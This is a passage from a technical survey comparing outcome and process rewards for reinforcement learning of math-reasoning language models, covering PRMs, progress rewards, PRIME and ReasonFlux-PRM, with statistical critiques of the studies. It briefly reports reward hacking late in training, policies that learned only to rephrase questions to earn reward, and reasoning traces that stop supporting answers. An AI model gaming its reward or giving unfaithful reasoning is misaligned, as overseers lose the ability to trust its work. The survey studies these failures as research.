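SFT could repair the weakness. Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama3.2-3B base model on 43,500 problems, using either full reasoning traces or only the final solutions. Training on full traces made the model's reasoning support its answers more often and allowed it to learn from eight problems or from majority votes. Further pre-training on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text increased these gains. The model needed both this pre-training and fine-tuning on full traces to learn well when 70% of the reference answers were wrong.

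### Accuracy and the quality of reasoning

Accuracy can also rise while the written reasoning becomes less useful, as in the chess experiment described earlier. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) measured two properties of reasoning on 40 kinds of puzzle.

Causal importance measures how much the answer depends on the trace. The experimenters cut the trace off after each token $k$ and record the probability $p_k$ that the model then gives to its original answer. With $p_T$ as the probability after the full trace, the score is

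$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T),$$

where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart the two probabilities are. A model that already knows that 16/64 is 1/4 scores near zero, however good its trace. If $p_k$ stays at 0.1 until the last token and then jumps to 0.9, the score is about 0.53 (in bits).

Sufficiency measures whether the trace is complete enough for a reader to follow. A second model reads the trace with the answer removed, once with the question and once without it. The trace is sufficient if the second model gives the same answer both times.

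Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, an instruction-tuned model, with correctness rewards. The causal importance of its reasoning fell on 19 of the 40 tasks, and the sufficiency of its reasoning fell on 17. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On tasks where both ended low, training the model to answer without any reasoning worked about as well.

A little SFT before the same reinforcement learning raised both measures on eight tasks where they had been near zero. Without SFT, causal importance ended near 0.05 and sufficiency below 0.1. With SFT on 64 traces from a stronger model, they reached about 0.4 and 0.65. Larger sets of traces also tended to give higher final accuracy, up to about 63%, compared with 30% without SFT. Most of these tasks involve manipulating grids or bits, so the size of the effect may differ in mathematics.

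These measures also need repeated runs. *Why2Speak* (2026) measured how much a model's behaviour depended on its reasoning, and the result varied more between runs with the same reward than between two different rewards.

### What the benchmarks can still measure

MATH500 and AIME are still useful for comparing small models, but leading models in late 2026 solve nearly all the problems in both. Even a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's solutions scored 94.1% on MATH500 in the 2025 retest, which leaves room to improve on only about 30 of the 500 questions.

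Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Right Answer, Wrong Method* that even on hard science and mathematics questions, leading models reached between 8.2% and 44.1% of their correct answers through shortcuts such as guessing or numerical search. Excluding these answers can change the ranking. GPT-5.5 scored higher than Kimi-K3 when all correct answers counted (48.1% to 46.9%), but lower when shortcuts were excluded (38.0% to 41.7%).

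The definition of a shortcut is debatable. In one of Ren and colleagues' examples, a model had to find six consecutive primes with a given product and searched near the product's sixth root. The search bypassed the intended method, but multiplying the six primes proves the answer, because a number has only one prime factorization.

### The minimum design for a fair comparison

| Part of the comparison | Minimum |
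|---|---|
| Starting point | The same SFT checkpoint for every reward, tested with the same script as the final models |
| Training | The same problems, prompts, length limit and total compute |
| Controls | A correctness-only reward, and one random-reward run per model family |
| Repeats | Three seeds per reward, using the same three for each, and more if the results vary widely |
| Choice of checkpoint | A step fixed in advance, or selection on separate validation problems |
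| Models | Two families, such as Qwen and Llama |
| Questions | Several hundred, including some written after the models' pre-training data was collected |
| Analysis | Many answers per question on small tests, and a paired comparison by question |
| Reasoning | A measure that did not serve as a reward in training |

Total compute includes running the reward model and sampling any extra rollouts. If these double the compute per step, the correctness-only run should get twice as many steps or rollouts.

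Comparing one learned reward with correctness alone takes 12 training runs, plus two random-reward controls, if each reward is tested on two model families with three seeds per family. Shortening the runs is a poor way to save compute because some of the reward hacking described earlier appeared only after several hundred steps.

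## Final accuracy under outcome and process rewards

In most experiments that start from the same checkpoint and change only the reward, final accuracy has been one to four points higher with a process reward than with an outcome reward. But several early studies used a trained model for the outcome reward, so their results do not show that step scores work better than an answer checker.

### Early tests on grade-school problems

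Uesato, Kushman and colleagues ran the first broad comparison of outcome and process rewards in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). They fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model on worked solutions from GSM8K, then applied expert iteration, a simple form of reinforcement learning. In expert iteration, the policy samples solutions, a reward source selects some of them, and SFT trains the policy to imitate the selected solutions. They varied only the selection rule, keeping the checkpoint, problems and sample size of 96 fixed.

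The correctness rule kept one random solution with the right answer. The outcome reward model (ORM) rule kept the solution that the ORM scored highest. The process reward model (PRM) rule built a solution step by step. At each step, the policy sampled 96 candidates, and the rule kept the one that the PRM scored highest and continued from there. The PRM was trained on 1,560 solutions in which people had marked the first major mistake.

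| Training | Wrong answers, single attempt | Wrong answers, majority of 96 | Right answers with flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 41.1% | 22.3% | 4.4% |
| SFT, then correctness | 35.0% | 20.2% | 3.7% |
| SFT, then ORM | 31.2% | 17.8% | 3.4% |
| SFT, then PRM | 34.4% | 17.6% | 3.8% |

On single attempts, the ORM reduced errors by 3.8 points more than the correctness rule did, a difference of about two standard errors on 1,319 test questions. Although the ORM only estimates correctness, it probably did better because it had learned to judge the reasoning. Its predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where bad steps rarely lead to right answers.

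The last column gives the flawed reasoning rate for answers that a reward model picked from 96 samples, based on people reading 200 correct answers per model. Each figure has a standard error of more than one point, so the three rewards are indistinguishable on this measure. Picking answers with a reward model had a much larger effect. Without it, the rate was 11.4% for the SFT model and 12.1% after correctness training. The choice of reward seemed to matter more when the model had no SFT, since replacing the correctness rule with an ORM lowered the rate from 12.4% to 5.5%.

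Two years later, an ORM gave almost no benefit to smaller models. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2 models on GSM8K with expert iteration and PPO, with and without an ORM. The table gives single-attempt accuracy for the 7B and 13B models.

| Start and algorithm | Correctness only (7B / 13B) | With ORM (7B / 13B) |
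|---|---|---|
| SFT, then expert iteration | 48% / 53% | 48% / 53% |
| SFT, then PPO | 44% / 51% | 46% / 51% |
| No SFT, expert iteration | 31% / 40% | 28% / 37% |
| No SFT, PPO | 32% / 41% | 29% / 38% |

The only gain was two points, for the smaller model with PPO, which is about one standard error. Without SFT, the ORM lowered accuracy by three points in all four comparisons. Rewarding each step for matching the reference solution did not help either, and left the 7B model at 43%.

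The selection rules may explain why the two studies disagree about expert iteration. When selecting by correctness, Uesato and colleagues kept one random correct solution per problem, so an ORM could improve on this by choosing a better one. Havrilla and colleagues kept every distinct correct solution among 96 samples, which left much less to gain from choosing. Their own explanation is that the policies hardly explored beyond what SFT had taught them, so a richer reward had little new behavior to reinforce.

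Reinforcement learning also added less to the checkpoint with more SFT. The 7B model scored 36% after two epochs of SFT and 41% after four, and PPO raised these scores to 43% and 44%, respectively. The version with less SFT also solved more problems at least once in 96 tries (80% versus 77%), which is consistent with later evidence against overtraining a checkpoint.

### Step scores against a trained outcome reward

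Wang, Li and colleagues tested their Monte Carlo PRM in reinforcement learning as well as in answer selection. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on MetaMATH, a set of mathematics problems with solutions, then applied PPO with either an ORM score at the end of each solution or a PRM score after each step. Both reward models started from Mistral-7B and were trained on the same pool of sampled solutions. A third method, rejection sampling fine-tuning, sampled eight solutions to each problem and trained on the correct ones.

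| Training | LLaMA2-7B, GSM8K | LLaMA2-7B, MATH | Mistral-7B, GSM8K | Mistral-7B, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 66.6% | 19.2% | 77.9% | 28.6% |
| Rejection sampling | 68.5% | 19.9% | 79.0% | 29.9% |
| PPO with ORM | 70.8% | 20.8% | 81.8% | 31.3% |
| PPO with PRM | 73.2% | 21.6% | 84.1% | 33.0% |

The PRM beat the ORM by 0.8 to 2.4 points in all four comparisons, though no single difference reaches two standard errors. The experiments don't include a baseline of PPO with an answer checker. Adding one would have taken almost no extra work, since the Monte Carlo labels already required reference answers.

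*DeepSeekMath* also found that GRPO did better on two benchmarks when the reward model scored each step than when it gave each solution one score. The experiment used a 1.3-billion-parameter SFT checkpoint, and the paper shows the result only as training curves. Both versions also beat a method that repeatedly fine-tuned the policy on its own correct answers. This is not evidence against answer checking, because that method differs from GRPO in its algorithm as well as its reward and never penalizes a wrong answer.

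Reward research then split in two directions. Late in 2024, Gao and colleagues included the checker's reward in their baseline and found that adding an outcome reward model (ORM) did not improve it. DeepSeek dropped learned reward models for reasoning in R1. Other researchers kept process rewards but changed what those rewards measure.

### Rewarding progress

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that a step should earn credit for how much it changes the chance of a right answer. Let $q_h$ be the probability that some model, called the prover, finishes the solution correctly after step $h$. An ordinary Monte Carlo PRM rewards $q_h$ itself. A progress reward is the difference

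$$A_h = q_h - q_{h-1}.$$

Suppose one partial solution has a 60% chance of success and its next step lowers this to 55%, while another has a 20% chance and its next step raises it to 40%. A reward of $q_h$ is higher for the first solution's step, 0.55 to 0.40, because it credits the step for the good position it started from. The progress reward is −0.05 for that step and +0.20 for the other.

Padding also earns different amounts under the two rewards. If a strong prover solves a problem 90% of the time, a step that restates the question earns 0.90 under the ordinary reward and 0 under the progress reward. When Setlur and colleagues trained policies on $q_h$ from strong provers, the policies learned only to rephrase the question.

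A progress reward credits a step for raising the chance of a correct final answer, even if the step is invalid. In the 16/64 example, cancelling the 6s earns credit because it makes the answer 1/4 more likely. Cancelling the 3s in 13/39 is the same mistake, but it loses credit because it makes a correct answer less likely. Setlur and colleagues accept this because they aim for a correct final answer, and they argue that a policy sometimes needs trivial or even wrong steps to find one.

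The method adds this reward to the usual outcome signal. A step's total credit is $Q^\pi_h + \alpha A_h$, where $Q^\pi_h$ is the policy's own chance of success after the step and $\alpha$ is a weight. Each step gets only its own change. If it were also credited with all later changes, the sum would collapse:

$$\sum_{k=h}^{H}(q_k - q_{k-1}) = q_H - q_{h-1}.$$

For a finished solution, $q_H$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not, and $q_{h-1}$ was fixed before the step. The update would then contain only correctness and a baseline.

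The prover has to be a different model from the policy, because the ordinary update already reflects the policy's own progress, and it has to be of moderate strength. A prover can be built by letting the policy make $K$ attempts and counting a success if any is right, which turns a success rate of $q$ into $1-(1-q)^K$. If a step raises a weak policy's $q$ from 0.02 to 0.05, four attempts widen the difference from 0.03 to 0.11. If a step raises a stronger policy's $q$ from 0.7 to 0.9, 32 attempts succeed almost every time both before and after the step, so the difference disappears.

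Setlur and colleagues prove a lower bound on improvement that rises with the variance of the prover's progress scores over the policy's steps and falls if the prover and the policy disagree strongly about which steps help. The bound implies that a prover weaker than the policy can be useful. Variance plays a similar role in Razin and colleagues' result for whole-solution rewards.

The main experiment used Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, fine-tuned on MATH and improved by rejection sampling, and a model trained to predict progress. Reinforcement learning with progress rewards raised accuracy by 11% for the smaller model and 15% for the larger, in each case over 7% more than outcome-only training. It also reached the outcome-only run's accuracy in about a sixth of the training iterations. The 2B SFT model was the better prover for both policies, even though both soon surpassed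 it.

The formula for the outcome-only run uses the true correctness of the final answer, but the text often calls the reward an ORM score. If an ORM supplied the reward, some of the 7% could come from the ORM's errors. The iteration count excludes the sampling needed to train the progress model.

### A reward model that learns from outcomes during training

Progress rewards still need many continuations per step, so retraining the reward model as the policy changes takes a lot of compute. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes PRIME, which avoids this by getting token-level rewards from a model trained only on whether answers are right.

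The reward model is itself a language model, $\pi_\phi$. Its score for a solution is

$$r_\phi(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \sum_t \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model and $\beta$ is 0.05. The probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, so the score splits exactly into one term per token, and each term is that token's reward. The KL penalty uses the same kind of log ratio, but here it is a reward.

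Training uses the ordinary ORM loss, with $\sigma(r_\phi(y))$ as the predicted probability that the solution is correct, so it needs no step labels. To predict 90% for a 500-token solution, the reward model must make each token about 9% more likely, on average, than the reference model does. Training gradually makes tokens typical of correct solutions more likely under $\pi_\phi$ and tokens typical of incorrect ones less likely.

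*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) introduced a reward model that learns to score steps without step labels, and tested it on choosing among finished answers. Adding step labels to the training data did not improve results. The training loss also works when right and wrong solutions are not paired or balanced, which suits reinforcement learning, where some problems yield mostly wrong rollouts.

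In PRIME, the policy, the reward model and the reference all start as copies of the SFT checkpoint. Every log ratio is therefore zero at first, and the policy initially learns from correctness alone. Each training step then runs as follows:

1. The policy samples four rollouts for each of 256 problems, and an answer checker or a set of tests scores them.
2. The software drops problems that are too easy or too hard for the current policy.
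3. The reward model scores every token of the remaining rollouts.
4. The reward model trains on the same rollouts and their correctness scores.
5. The policy trains on an advantage that adds the two signals.

For rollout $i$ of $K$, the advantage at token $t$ is

$$A_t^i = \sum_{s \ge t} \gamma^{s-t}\left[r_\phi(y_s^i) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\bar r_\phi(y^j)\right] + r_o(y^i) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \ne i} r_o(y^j).$$

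Here $r_o$ is correctness, $\bar r_\phi$ is a rollout's average token reward, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. Each signal has its own RLOO baseline, which is the average of that signal over the other rollouts. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* notes that PRIME does not divide by the standard deviation, so it does not amplify small score differences the way GRPO does.

Cui and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 230,000 solutions and tested PRIME with four reinforcement learning algorithms. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics and two programming benchmarks after 240 steps. The fine-tuned model averaged 28.8% before reinforcement learning.

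| Algorithm | Correctness only | With PRIME |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 36.9% as printed, 38.1% recomputed | 41.0% |
| REINFORCE | 36.0% | 37.8% |
| GRPO | 36.1% | 37.8% |
| PPO | 35.8% | 39.4% |

The seven RLOO scores average 38.1%, which does not match the printed average. If the scores are right, the gain for PRIME's main configuration is 2.9 points, not 4.1. The average rose with all four algorithms, which is better evidence than any single gap. With GRPO, however, more than half of the increase came from answering two more AIME questions correctly.

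The paper's headline gain of 15.1 points compares the SFT checkpoint with PRIME after 592 steps, so it includes any gain that training on correctness alone would have produced. The paper also highlights a 6.9% improvement over outcome-only training, measured by reward on the training problems.

Cui and colleagues also compared frozen reward models with ones that kept learning. They trained a reward model on 500,000 extra solutions before reinforcement learning began. When they froze it, its accuracy at distinguishing correct rollouts from incorrect ones started high but steadily fell as the policy changed. Updating it on fresh rollouts reversed the decline and produced a better policy. The best policy came from a reward model that started as a copy of the SFT checkpoint instead of being trained in advance. Cui and colleagues suggest that this model fitted the policy better because it had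 learned only from the policy's own rollouts.

A more accurate reward model did not always help. Updating the reward model before scoring each batch, instead of after, made its scores more accurate but left the policy's training reward about the same.

It is less clear that the gains come from crediting individual tokens. Without discounting, the process rewards from token $t$ onward add up to the score of the whole solution minus the score of the part before $t$. Cui and colleagues tested a version that leaves out the whole-solution score but still subtracts the score of the earlier part. It averaged 36.6%, against 37.8% for REINFORCE with the full PRIME reward. Part of PRIME's benefit may therefore come from the whole-solution score, which acts as an ORM that stays up to date.

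### Newer comparisons and other subjects

*GRPO-VPS* (2026) compares GRPO with and without process supervision on four benchmarks. Process supervision raised average accuracy from 41.0% to 43.6% in one set of runs and from 51.2% to 52.3% in another. In the first set, accuracy rose by 8.1 points on one benchmark but fell by 3.3 on another. S-GRPO, a rival process-supervised method, averaged 39.1% and 49.6%, worse than GRPO without process supervision in both sets, so whether process supervision helped depended on how the reward was designed.

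There is little evidence outside mathematics. Across PRIME's four comparisons, accuracy rose by an average of 2.3 points on LeetCode programming problems and 0.6 points on LiveCodeBench, another programming test. With GRPO, LiveCodeBench accuracy fell. Xu and colleagues found larger gains on the document questions described earlier, but the largest came from rules and human-annotated evidence.

*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) adapts the log-ratio reward to agents, which act in an environment over many turns. Its reward model learns from pairs of attempts at the same task. The probability that attempt 1 is better than attempt 2 is

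$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \sigma\left(\sum_t r_t^1 - \sum_t r_t^2\right),$$

where $r_t$ is the log-ratio reward for one action. This allows for tasks in which attempts differ in quality instead of simply passing or failing. The paper describes PRIME as limited to pass-or-fail outcomes, although Cui and colleagues rewarded programs for the fraction of tests they passed.

### The results side by side

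Each row compares runs within one study. Accuracies from different rows are not comparable, because the models, benchmarks and evaluation settings differ.

| Study | Starting point | Algorithm | Rewards compared | Benchmark | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | 70B, SFT | Expert iteration | Correctness → ORM | GSM8K | 65.0% → 68.8% |
| Uesato and colleagues | 70B, SFT | Expert iteration | Correctness → PRM | GSM8K | 65.0% → 65.6% |
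| Wang, Li and colleagues | Mistral-7B, SFT | PPO | ORM → PRM | MATH | 31.3% → 33.0% |
| *DeepSeekMath* | 1.3B, SFT | GRPO | One trained score → step scores | Two benchmarks | Higher with step scores |
| Havrilla and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, SFT | PPO | Correctness → with ORM | GSM8K | 44% → 46% |
| Setlur and colleagues | Gemma 2B and 9B, SFT and rejection sampling | Policy gradient | Outcome → with progress | MATH | Over 7% higher |
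| Gao and colleagues | Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | PPO | Correctness → with capped PRM | MATH | 30.6% → 31.4% |
| Cui and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, SFT | RLOO | Correctness → with PRIME | Seven benchmarks | 38.1% → 41.0% |
| Cheng and colleagues (PURE) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, no SFT | RLOO | Checker → PRM, with checker on 10% | Five benchmarks | 48.3% → 53.3% |
| Zou and colleagues (ReasonFlux-PRM) | See next section | GRPO | Correctness → with trajectory score | See next section | See next section |
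| *GRPO-VPS* | Two sets of runs | GRPO | Correctness → with process supervision | Four benchmarks | 41.0% → 43.6%; 51.2% → 52.3% |
| Agrawal and colleagues (VeriGate) | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | GRPO | Correctness → with PRM in all-wrong groups | Six benchmarks | 24.8% → 27.8% |

Most of these gains come from a single run per reward, and many of the later ones were measured with Qwen models on benchmarks the models may have memorized, so a difference of one or two points in one row means little.

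### What separates the gains from the failures

How much a reward model can add depends most on whether reference answers are available. If they are, a checker can determine correctness directly, and an ORM only estimates it. An ORM made almost no difference to final accuracy in Gao and colleagues' runs, and it raised accuracy in only one of Havrilla and colleagues' eight comparisons. A PRM can add more, but few of the gains in the table came from long runs in which a PRM replaced the checker. Replacing the checker is also riskier for a weak model. When Agrawal and colleagues trained on a PRM score alone, the 1.5B model's accuracy collapsed, but the 7B model averaged 40.9%, about a percentage point below its result with a correctness reward.

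The reward model also has to suit the policy, but the evidence conflicts on whether it must be updated during training. PRIME's frozen reward model lost accuracy throughout the run. Setlur and colleagues' progress model also stayed fixed, yet it kept helping after the policy surpassed the prover. The reward model and policy don't need to share a base model. Wang, Li and colleagues' PRM was built on Mistral, but on GSM8K it helped LLaMA2 as much as Mistral. On MATH, its advantage over the ORM was 1.7 points for Mistral and 0.8 for LLaMA2.

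How a PRM's scores enter the update can matter more than their accuracy. Gao and colleagues ruined training when they added up a PRM's step scores, but the same PRM gave a slight gain once they capped the total. Setlur and colleagues saw a similar contrast between rewarding a step for reaching a good position and rewarding it for how much it improved the position.

Stronger checkpoints usually gain less, as with VeriGate and Gao and colleagues' method. In Setlur and colleagues' experiments, however, the larger model gained more from reinforcement learning with progress rewards than the smaller one. A checkpoint can also be too weak, as in Havrilla and colleagues' runs without SFT, where the ORM did harm.

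### Faster learning and higher final accuracy

A reward can speed up training without changing final accuracy. With Havrilla and colleagues' ORM, accuracy improved in fewer rollouts, but the runs without it caught up in nearly every comparison that started from SFT.

Setlur and colleagues have the best evidence for both effects. Their 2B policy trained with progress rewards learned faster and reached higher final accuracy than the outcome-only policy. It also solved over 7% more problems at least once in $N$ tries, for every $N$ up to 128. With 64 or more tries, the outcome-only policy did worse than the SFT checkpoint. Progress rewards can reinforce a useful step inside a wrong solution, which probably helps the policy keep using a wider range of approaches.

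PRIME's case is less settled. It reached the outcome-only run's training reward in 40% of the steps, but accuracy on the benchmarks followed a different course:

| Steps | PRIME | Correctness only |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 36.8% | – |
| 160 | 36.5% | – |
| 240 | 41.0% | 38.1% (printed as 36.9%) |
| 320 | 41.7% | – |
| 592 | 43.9% | – |

If the recomputed average is right, PRIME at step 160 still scored below the outcome-only run's final score, so its speed advantage is smaller on new problems than on the training problems. The outcome-only run stopped at step 240, while PRIME gained almost three more points after that. It would take a longer outcome-only run to show whether rewarding correctness alone would have reached the same level.

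Faster learning is valuable to a developer with a fixed budget even if both rewards end at the same accuracy. The saving has to be measured in total compute, because a method that halves the number of steps but doubles the compute per step saves none. PRIME runs and updates a second model as large as the policy at every step, and progress rewards need many sampled continuations before reinforcement learning starts.

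## Using one reward model in both stages

A reward model can be used to choose the worked solutions that a model imitates in SFT, and then to score that model's rollouts in reinforcement learning. Training one reward model for both jobs saves effort, but the benefits might overlap, because SFT may already have taught the policy to produce what the reward model scores highly. In the most direct test, Zou and colleagues got their best MATH500 result for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, by using ReasonFlux-PRM in both stages. Reinforcement learning added to the gain from SFT, but the experiment did not show whether data chosen by a reward model leads to a better final policy than other SFT data.

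### Choosing SFT data with ReasonFlux-PRM

Zou and colleagues included ReasonFlux-PRM in the SFT selection test described earlier. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct separately on each PRM's 1,000 highest-scoring solutions from a large pool, on 1,000 random solutions, and on 1,000 chosen by people. They did not train the resulting models further with reinforcement learning.

| Selection method | AIME24 | AIME25 | MATH500 | GPQA-Diamond |
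|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 16.7% | 20.0% | 68.4% | 34.8% |
| Human choice | 33.3% | 33.3% | 78.8% | 41.4% |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 13.3% | 6.7% | 67.8% | 33.3% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 13.3% | 13.3% | 71.8% | 37.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 26.7% | 20.0% | 73.2% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 33.3% | 26.7% | 77.0% | 39.4% |
| ReasonFlux-PRM-7B | 40.0% | 33.3% | 84.8% | 47.5% |

On MATH500, ReasonFlux-PRM beat random selection by 16.4 points, which is far too large a gap to be chance. It beat human selection by 6.0 points, or about 2.5 standard errors. ReasonFlux-PRM and human selection differed by 12 questions on GPQA-Diamond, two on AIME24 and none on AIME25. The 1,000 selected solutions also gave better MATH500 accuracy than all 59,000 in the pool.

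It is unclear whether every PRM selected solutions from the same pool. The main text describes 59,000 solutions from Google's Gemini, but an appendix describes selecting from OpenThoughts-114K, whose solutions come from DeepSeek-R1. If ReasonFlux-PRM selected from DeepSeek-R1's solutions and the other PRMs from Gemini's, part of its advantage could come from a better teacher model. ReasonFlux-PRM was also trained on examples from OpenThoughts-114K.

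ReasonFlux-PRM ranks a solution by its average step score plus $\alpha$ times its overall score. Zou and colleagues tried four values of $\alpha$:

| Benchmark | $\alpha = 0.1$ | $\alpha = 0.8$ | $\alpha = 1.0$ | $\alpha = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 81.2% | 83.6% | 84.8% | 83.2% |
| AIME24 | 26.7% | 40.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| AIME25 | 6.7% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 40.0% |

Giving the overall score very little weight seems to hurt, but results at the three larger weights differ by at most eight questions on MATH500 and two on AIME24. The result in the main comparison matches none of these columns, because its AIME24 score appears only at $\alpha = 0.8$ and its MATH500 score only at $\alpha = 1.0$. If it combines the best scores from several models, ReasonFlux-PRM had more chances to do well than its rivals. At $\alpha = 1.0$, ReasonFlux-PRM would tie with human choice on both AIME tests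 and keep its lead on MATH500.

### Rewarding rollouts with ReasonFlux-PRM

For reinforcement learning, Zou and colleagues ran GRPO on 10,000 competition problems with six rollouts per problem. The policies were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general model, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had already been through SFT on DeepSeek-R1's solutions.

| Policy | Reward | AIME24 | AIME25 | MATH500 | GPQA-Diamond |
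|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Answer checker | 12.9% | 11.1% | 73.6% | 32.7% |
| | With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 12.9% | 13.3% | 74.8% | 32.4% |
| | With ReasonFlux-PRM-7B | 16.3% | 17.1% | 77.2% | 34.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Answer checker | 50.2% | 38.3% | 89.6% | 47.1% |
| | With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 51.2% | 40.8% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| | With ReasonFlux-PRM-7B | 54.6% | 44.2% | 94.8% | 51.6% |

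ReasonFlux-PRM raised average accuracy over the answer checker by 3.8 points for the general model and 5.0 points for the distilled one. The Qwen PRM raised it by 0.8 and 2.2 points. Both PRMs helped more when the policy had already learned to write long thinking traces, but the two policies also differ in other ways.

The distilled model's baseline, trained with only the answer checker, ended at 89.6% on MATH500, which looks low. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 94.1% for a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, without this reinforcement learning. Different evaluation settings may explain the gap, but training with the checker alone may also have lowered accuracy, and the PRM may have prevented that loss. A score for the policy before reinforcement learning would have settled this.

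It is also unclear how many runs each score averages. Zou and colleagues describe each figure as a mean over 16 independent runs, but the six MATH500 scores are probably from single passes. All six are multiples of 0.2, as any score from one pass over 500 questions would be. Six averages would all be multiples of 0.2 by chance only about once in 64 times.

The weight $\beta$ sets how much of the reward comes from the PRM. The general model's MATH500 accuracy was 73.6% at $\beta = 0.1$, the same as with the checker alone, and rose to 74.4% at 0.3, 75.2% at 0.5 and 76.8% at 0.8. At $\beta = 0.8$, correctness has little influence on the total reward. With a trajectory score of 1.6, as in the earlier 16/64 example, the PRM contributes 1.28 and a correct answer adds only 0.2.

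This result conflicts with the results described earlier for six models, on which a weighted mixture did worse than correctness alone. It is also unclear which reward was used. The main text of Zou and colleagues' paper gives the mixture formula, but an appendix describes replacing the answer checker's reward with the PRM's score, which would mean $\beta = 1$. Anyone repeating the experiment should test both rewards.

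A smaller version of ReasonFlux-PRM, with 1.5 billion parameters, added almost nothing. With it, the general model scored 73.8% on MATH500 and 30.8% on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 73.6% and 32.7% with the checker. The distilled model scored 90.4% and 48.5%, about one point higher on each test than with the checker.

The 7-billion-parameter PRM can sometimes locate a mistake. In one example, its score fell from 0.895 to 0.297 at the step where a solution began to minimize a term it needed to maximize. The GRPO formula does not use the location, because it averages the step scores and gives every token in the rollout the same advantage.

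### Combining the two uses

Zou and colleagues started the joint experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, either as released or after SFT on 1,000 solutions selected by ReasonFlux-PRM. They then ran reinforcement learning with each of the three rewards and measured accuracy on MATH500.

| Reward in reinforcement learning | Without SFT | With SFT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer checker | 74.0% | 84.8% | +10.8 |
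| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 75.4% | 87.6% | +12.2 |
| ReasonFlux-PRM-7B | 77.0% | 89.8% | +12.8 |

With the answer checker as the reward, SFT added 10.8 points. Using ReasonFlux-PRM as the reward added 3.0 points without SFT and 5.0 points after it. The full gain of 15.8 points is therefore

$$10.8 + 3.0 + 2.0,$$

where the last term, the interaction, is what the two stages achieved together beyond the sum of their separate gains. If the separate gains had merely added up, the final score would have been 87.8%. The paper highlights a gain of 12.8 points, but both models in that comparison had ReasonFlux-PRM as their reward, so it measures the effect of SFT.

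Reusing the same reward model was probably not the main reason for the extra 2.0 points. The Qwen PRM's benefit also grew after SFT, from 1.4 points to 2.8, even though that model did not select the SFT data. ReasonFlux-PRM's lead over the Qwen PRM grew from 1.6 points to 2.2, an increase of three questions out of 500.

The interaction itself could also be chance. If the four scores behind it are independent single passes, its standard error is

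$$100\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{4}\frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{500}} \approx 3.4 \text{ points}.$$

This is a cautious estimate, since all four models answered the same questions. The paper gives four results for apparently similar training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with ReasonFlux-PRM, ranging only from 76.8% to 77.6%. If these are separate runs, and runs after SFT vary as little, repeating the experiment on MATH500 would probably show the interaction again, though a different set of questions might not. MATH500 is also a weak test for Qwen models, which may have memorized many of its questions.

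A bigger gap in the evidence is that Zou and colleagues did not run reinforcement learning after SFT on random or human-chosen solutions. The 10.8 points could come largely from learning to write long thinking traces, which another set of 1,000 solutions might teach equally well. ReasonFlux-PRM's large advantage over random selection appeared in a 14-billion-parameter model before reinforcement learning. Such differences can disappear during reinforcement learning. In the experiment with corrupted GSM8K solutions, a gap of about 30 points after SFT shrank to half a point or less after GRPO.

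There is also no score for the 7-billion-parameter model after SFT alone, so the data do not show how much reinforcement learning with the checker improved it.

ReasonFlux-PRM remained useful for choosing among finished answers after SFT. The 14-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on solutions selected by ReasonFlux-PRM generated up to 16 answers per problem. When ReasonFlux-PRM was also used to pick the final answer, accuracy kept rising with the number of answers, and the gains were larger than with majority voting or other PRMs. The fine-tuned model therefore still made some mistakes that ReasonFlux-PRM could detect.

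### Larger pipelines and tasks with tools

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report*, reused one reward model more extensively. They labelled sampled solutions by checking their final answers and trained an ORM to rank correct solutions above wrong ones. They used the ORM to select solutions for SFT, trained a better SFT model on them, and used that model to improve the ORM for the next round. The final ORM contributed to the reward in GRPO and then helped select answers from the finished model.

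The developers used different safeguards for the ORM in each stage. For SFT problems with known answers, they kept only correct solutions. For synthetic problems without known answers, they estimated the answer by a weighted majority vote and kept the solutions with the highest reward scores, so a mistake shared across solutions could enter the data. In GRPO, the reward formula described earlier scored every right answer above every wrong one. They also restricted GRPO to problems that SFT models had solved in two to five of eight attempts, which makes groups with both right and wrong answers more likely.

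After all this training, the ORM could still improve the choice of answers. The table shows average accuracy on seven English-language benchmarks.

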